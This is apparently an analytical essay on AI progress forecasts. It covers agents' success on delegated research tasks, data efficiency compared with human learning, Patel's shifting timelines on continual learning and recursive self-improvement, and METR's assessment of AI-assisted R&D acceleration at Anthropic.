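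OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents finished delegated research tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI, between March and October that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These percentages allow a rough check on Naam's figure. The check assumes that success falls along a logistic curve as tasks get longer, as METR does when fitting its horizons, and that the tasks in each group all have the length at the group's geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. October's success rates then imply an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, reasonably close to Naam's 12, and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 had about the same 50% horizon on METR's benchmark tasks in August 2025, more than a year earlier.

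The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. On this estimate, the length of task that agents finish half the time more than doubled in seven months, while the length they finish 80% of the time hardly changed. The 80% figures are only rough estimates because they lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and may simply have got better at choosing ones that suit an agent.

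Some failures may occur because real requests are sometimes impossible as stated. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of a very short 80% horizon, but they do little to explain why agents failed to finish 54% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone.

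Performance also varies widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found that AI had automated some components of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

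Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe a case of long, messy work in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. The three Google employees left Gemini 4 Argon running for 11 hours on an existing project with nearly 800 source files and nearly 17,000 tests, and told it to find what was slowing the program down. Two of its changes went into the product. One part of the software became about 40% faster in long sessions, and another became 21% faster. Reviewers rejected four other changes. The run was useful, but it still needed people who could tell good changes from bad ones.

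METR has tried to test that kind of judgement directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

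This is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning mostly improves what trainers can check. But the division between what they can and can't check isn't clean. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop", but also told the company that its coding agent had helped produce key pretraining ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI.

### Learning from a childhood's worth of words

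The Skeptic's argument about benchmarks rested on a more general one, that a model needing so much data must not be generalising. Patel returned to this point in June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026). He estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to about a million times as many.

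By Patel's account, models also need far more training than people do after pretraining. He says each professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample solutions and marking schemes, and reinforcement learning may put a model through hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice. He thinks developers have mainly widened the range of things their models train on, and doubts that the models have become much better learners. He sees a sign of this in how quickly open models catch up with the best closed ones, which they trail by about four months. Collecting a model's answers lets competitors copy data but not training methods.

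Larger models learn more from each token, but adding parameters would do little to close the gap, according to the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a model makes the best use of its computation, moving a little of it from parameters to data leaves the loss unchanged. This requires the parameter term, A/N^α, to be β/α times as large as the data term, B/D^β. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is 0.82 times as large.

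Now let N become infinite. The parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term shrinks only as D^0.28 grows, the amount of data the model needs falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. The exact constants don't change the answer much. If both exponents were 0.35, it would be 7.2. Either figure is tiny compared with a gap of a hundred thousand or a million.

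The calculation assumes a model with the best balance of parameters and data, but developers often train on far more data than that. If a model has 100 times fewer parameters than would be best for its data, its parameter term is about 4.8 times larger, and infinite parameters would cut its data needs by about 300 times. Small models therefore account for some of the millionfold gap. But matching such a model trained on 180 trillion tokens would still take 600 billion tokens, or 3,000 childhoods' worth, even with infinite parameters. Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve still stands, at least if the formula holds so far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to.

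Patel rejects the common reply that evolution did our pretraining for us. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, with only 1–2% of it coding for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome is nearer 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his argument.) Evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning, but it can't have stored anything like a trained network in the genome. Evolution also doesn't explain why an already trained model needs so much more material than an educated adult to learn a new programming language.

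He also considers the sights and sounds of childhood, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. People born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent, so it probably doesn't explain why human learning is efficient.

A stronger reply is that a trained model can often pick up a new pattern at once from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. ARC measures something very similar, since each grid puzzle gives only a handful of examples of a rule. A score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 means that a very wasteful training process has produced a model that can learn certain kinds of rule from few examples. However, the model loses what it has learned when the session ends.

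Wasteful training may not matter much commercially either. No employer would pay for a person to read every public code repository before starting work, but a developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Patel makes this point himself about common tasks, which developers can train for in advance. He expects it to fail for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, and he counts software engineering among them.

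The Skeptic was right that models need a lot of data, and training sets have grown since. But it did not follow that models "simply are not generalizing", and the mathematical proofs and ARC scores are hard to reconcile with that claim. The need for data does seem to predict that models will be weak at tasks with few examples to learn from and no quick way to check the results.

The research group Forethought expects this weakness to matter most when AI does original research. Its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that models learned about the transformer, the design they are built on, from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. A technique that an AI has just invented has none of these, so a model may match human researchers when working with existing methods but fall behind them when working with its own discoveries. Forethought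 thinks developers can overcome this by generating examples or finding learning algorithms that need less data, though progress would be slower.

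## How did Patel change his own forecast?

Patel returned to the question several times after 2023, and each time he forecast a somewhat different event.

| Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AI can automate most cognitive labour | 70% by 2040 |
| June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 50% by 2028 |
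| June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| July 2025 | AGI (the figure in his book *The Scaling Era*) | 60% by 2040 |
| December 2025 | AI can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | "in the next decade or two" |
| November 2026 | AI is as good at AI research as the best people | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence: AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

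Patel's dates don't form one series because they are for different events. Doing a small firm's taxes is much easier than automating most jobs, and matching the best expert in every field is much harder. But his forecasts from December 2025 and November 2026 can be compared, because in the later one he expected a harder event years sooner.

The 60% figure should be read with some caution. In *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*, a July 2025 podcast from Limitless, a host quoted it to Patel from the book. Patel didn't dispute the number, and explained that things tend to take longer than people expect and that solving the known problems might reveal new ones.

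### Learning on the job

By June 2025, Patel thought AI's lack of continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it, was a huge obstacle to getting useful work out of it. Neither character in the 2023 debate asked whether a finished model could learn this way. The essay came closest in its appendix, where Patel discussed insight.

Patel made the case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These short tasks with text input and output ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had started out imperfect too, but they noticed small things, thought about what his audience liked, and got better, whereas the models did not.

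Patel compares rewriting a prompt after each bad answer to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Normally a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In Patel's example, the teacher sends the child away at the first mistake and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next child has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions, without any practice, and when that child fails too, the teacher improves them for a third. Patel argues that no instructions would ever be good enough.

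Models do learn within a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but its suggestions improve after he rewrites them. The model then loses what it learned about his style when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses long sessions into summaries to keep some of what it has learned. Patel found that it would then undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expects summaries to fail more often outside software, where less of what a worker knows is written down.

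He didn't think the other obvious fixes, reinforcement learning and very long sessions, would be enough either. Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model a particular skill, but they have to build practice tasks for every small part of a job. Very long sessions need a lot of computation. Patel explained on the Limitless podcast that in a transformer, the computation needed for attention, which relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the text's length. Going from a million tokens to a billion would take about a million times as much computation.

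Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even without further progress, companies could automate such work within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel was much more optimistic about the longer run. He expected that copies of a model that could learn on the job would work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single model would in effect be learning every job at once.

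### Why he expected the odds to fall after 2030

Patel also argued in June 2025 that AGI would probably come by about 2030 or else take much longer. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing more than fourfold a year, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. He thought this couldn't continue past 2030, because there wouldn't be enough chips or electricity and training would take up too large a share of GDP. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones.

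His own numbers give a rough idea of the drop. His forecasts of 50% by 2032 and 60% by 2040 describe only approximately the same event. If we treat them as the same, the chance of it happening in any given year, assuming it hasn't happened already, is about 9% up to 2032 and under 3% afterwards.

### Three replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he and Patel agreed about most things. He expected something comparable to the tax milestone in early 2028. They disagreed mainly about when AI would learn on the job. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He thought that AI able to outperform the best programmers would speed up research on algorithms, so an advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 might come within months. He also thought developers could partly achieve learning on the job by retraining a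 model every week, and later every day, on data from its own work.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 but disagreed about reinforcement learning. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. Greenblatt argued that models are worse at this in two measurable ways: they judge their own work less reliably, and they learn less from each attempt. Both were already improving. He also thought that developers would probably automate AI research before models could learn as efficiently as the best people. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3e23 FLOP of computation, so a training run of 1e27 FLOP equals more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that could learn as well as a person from the same computation would very quickly become superhuman.

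The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Patel hadn't tried hard enough. He said Patel could start each session with examples of his own editing, and programmers could write the reason for an optimisation next to the code. He also argued that employers put years into training people, while hardly anyone had put comparable effort into an AI "employee". Mowshowitz would have bet on earlier dates for both of Patel's milestones.

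Mowshowitz's suggestions would probably help with Patel's transcripts, but they work less well for the kind of job Patel had in mind, where the worker can't say in advance which examples will matter. Greenblatt's reply was more damaging, because even if Patel was right about learning on the job, AI research might not require it.

### Two predictions for 2026

Bricken and his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas had also predicted that reliable computer-using agents would exist by the end of 2026. A user would be able to tell an AI to do their taxes, and it would search their email and orders, ask people for missing invoices, check doubtful expenses with the user and file the return.

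Patel bet against this for three reasons. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes each training attempt expensive. There is no store of recorded computer use to pretrain on comparable to the one for text. Even ideas that look simple take a long time to get working; by his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1. Mowshowitz replied that tax work breaks down into small steps, most of which are easy to check.

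The prediction's deadline is still a few weeks away. By September 2026 agents were doing some office work for Patel's own team, according to a sponsor's message that accompanied Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. It describes an agent that opens an interview transcript on its own computer and matches his notes to the right moments. The message is a paid advertisement, and this chore is far smaller than a week of chasing receipts. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks delegated to them without help. Performance on research is an imperfect guide to performance on paperwork, but Patel's prediction looks likely to prove correct.

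His other prediction for 2026 was that some lab would release a feature it *called* continual learning, and that this would be real but partial progress. That prediction is easy to meet, and Patel's later statements don't show whether any lab met it. In August 2026, the introduction to Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, still listed continual learning among the things that would come "eventually". As he had expected, the full human version therefore hadn't arrived.

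### Could an AI that learns poorly invent AGI?

Patel stated his doubts most strongly in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). AI companies were paying for thousands of practice tasks to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel took this as a sign that models weren't about to learn on the job as people do, because if they were, the companies wouldn't need to teach these skills in advance. And if models weren't about to learn this way, he argued, AGI wasn't close.

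Patel gave the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. He argued that the model would have to learn it for the way one particular lab prepares its slides, and then learn each of her other small tasks in turn. A person picks up hundreds of such tasks without anyone building a training programme.

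Some opponents answered that the companies only needed to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn. Patel found this "super implausible". People had been working on the problem for most of a century, and he couldn't see how an automated researcher that lacked a child's ability to learn would solve it.

Even so, his tone had changed more than his dates. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years after a first partial version in 2026, which would put it between 2031 and 2036. The 2032 date he gave in June falls within that range.

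Eleven months later he accepted the argument he had called implausible. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers soon, and then to make so much progress in one year that it overtakes human experts in every field. He says his views changed over about three months of arguing about the question, both on and off his podcast.

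His main reason was AI's success in mathematics. In his view, AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want new concepts and theories, which models have not shown they can supply, while AI companies mostly want a training method that works better, whether or not anyone understands why. Working through thousands of small, well-defined questions adds little to mathematics but could be very valuable in AI.

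He illustrates this with an argument from Douglas, whose forecast he had bet against. Douglas thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because they already knew about attention and some of its advantages. If many advances could still be made by combining known ideas, then wide knowledge and endless patience may be enough to find them.

Patel kept the premise of his 2025 essays, that models couldn't learn like people. That November he still said that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. But he gave up the essays' conclusion, which had always been the weaker part. A process doesn't need to learn like a child to produce something that does. Evolution produced the human brain by wasteful trial and selection. On the Limitless podcast, Patel mentioned an estimate that this took 1e40 FLOP, about 20 trillion times the computation that went into Grok 4. An automated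 researcher would have to search far more efficiently than evolution did, but it could start from everything people already know about AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Patel also cites evidence from inside the AI companies. The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much the companies use AI and don't show how much faster they make progress.

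METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They looked at benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computation didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed 80% of it to help from AI.

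If Anthropic's pace of progress went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI. AI is then multiplying it by about 1.7.

The estimate is uncertain, however. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. With a speed-up of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI would multiply progress by only about 1.3. The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, though the internal models rule out that reading.

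Outsiders can't check much of this. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and said the company had removed most of the evidence it found most informative. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

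METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Patel's forecast requires much more acceleration, because he expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A doubling of the pace supports the direction of his argument, but it is well short of sixfold.

### What the objectors said

On 24 November, Patel answered some of his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who used AI every day at work, was seeing nothing like what Patel described and asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Patel largely agreed about the present, saying that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. But he said his argument only required AI to become very good at AI research, which would then produce models that were better at everything else.

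Cindy Wu objected that improving a score is easier than turning a vague goal into a measurement that a model can score well on only by achieving that goal. Wu thinks creating such measurements is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measurements already exist, including pretraining loss, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

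Loss is easy to measure, but it doesn't capture many differences in ability. GPT-4o and o3, for example, had almost identical losses and very different abilities. Learning new games quickly is closer to what Patel says models lack, and an automated researcher could work on it directly. The relativity test is much harder than what Einstein did, since a model with no text after 1700 would also have to rediscover two centuries of physics and mathematics.

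On data, Patel cited his experiments with Jerry Han and said that pretraining data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That is a reasonable answer for pretraining, but in December 2025 he had stressed that companies were paying doctors and other specialists billions of dollars to write examples for later stages of training. An automated researcher would need to replace those specialists or find a way to train models with fewer examples.

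### Forecasters who still disagree

In September, before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, so the further gains add only 11–25% to the original before the process dies out. Naam said that better data could change his mind.

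Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also doubts that better software alone can keep the loop going. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil asks what happens if AI researchers have a fixed amount of computation and no new data from the outside world. Patel's scenario requires them to keep finding more efficient methods until efficiency has improved by many orders of magnitude, and Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they will. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

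Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50%. He thinks that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that the inefficient learning of current models will then disappear fairly quickly. He gave Patel essentially the same reply in June 2025.

By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. An AI that mastered unfamiliar games about as quickly as a person does would show the kind of learning Patel has found missing since 2025. Beating each game only after long practice would be much weaker evidence of that.
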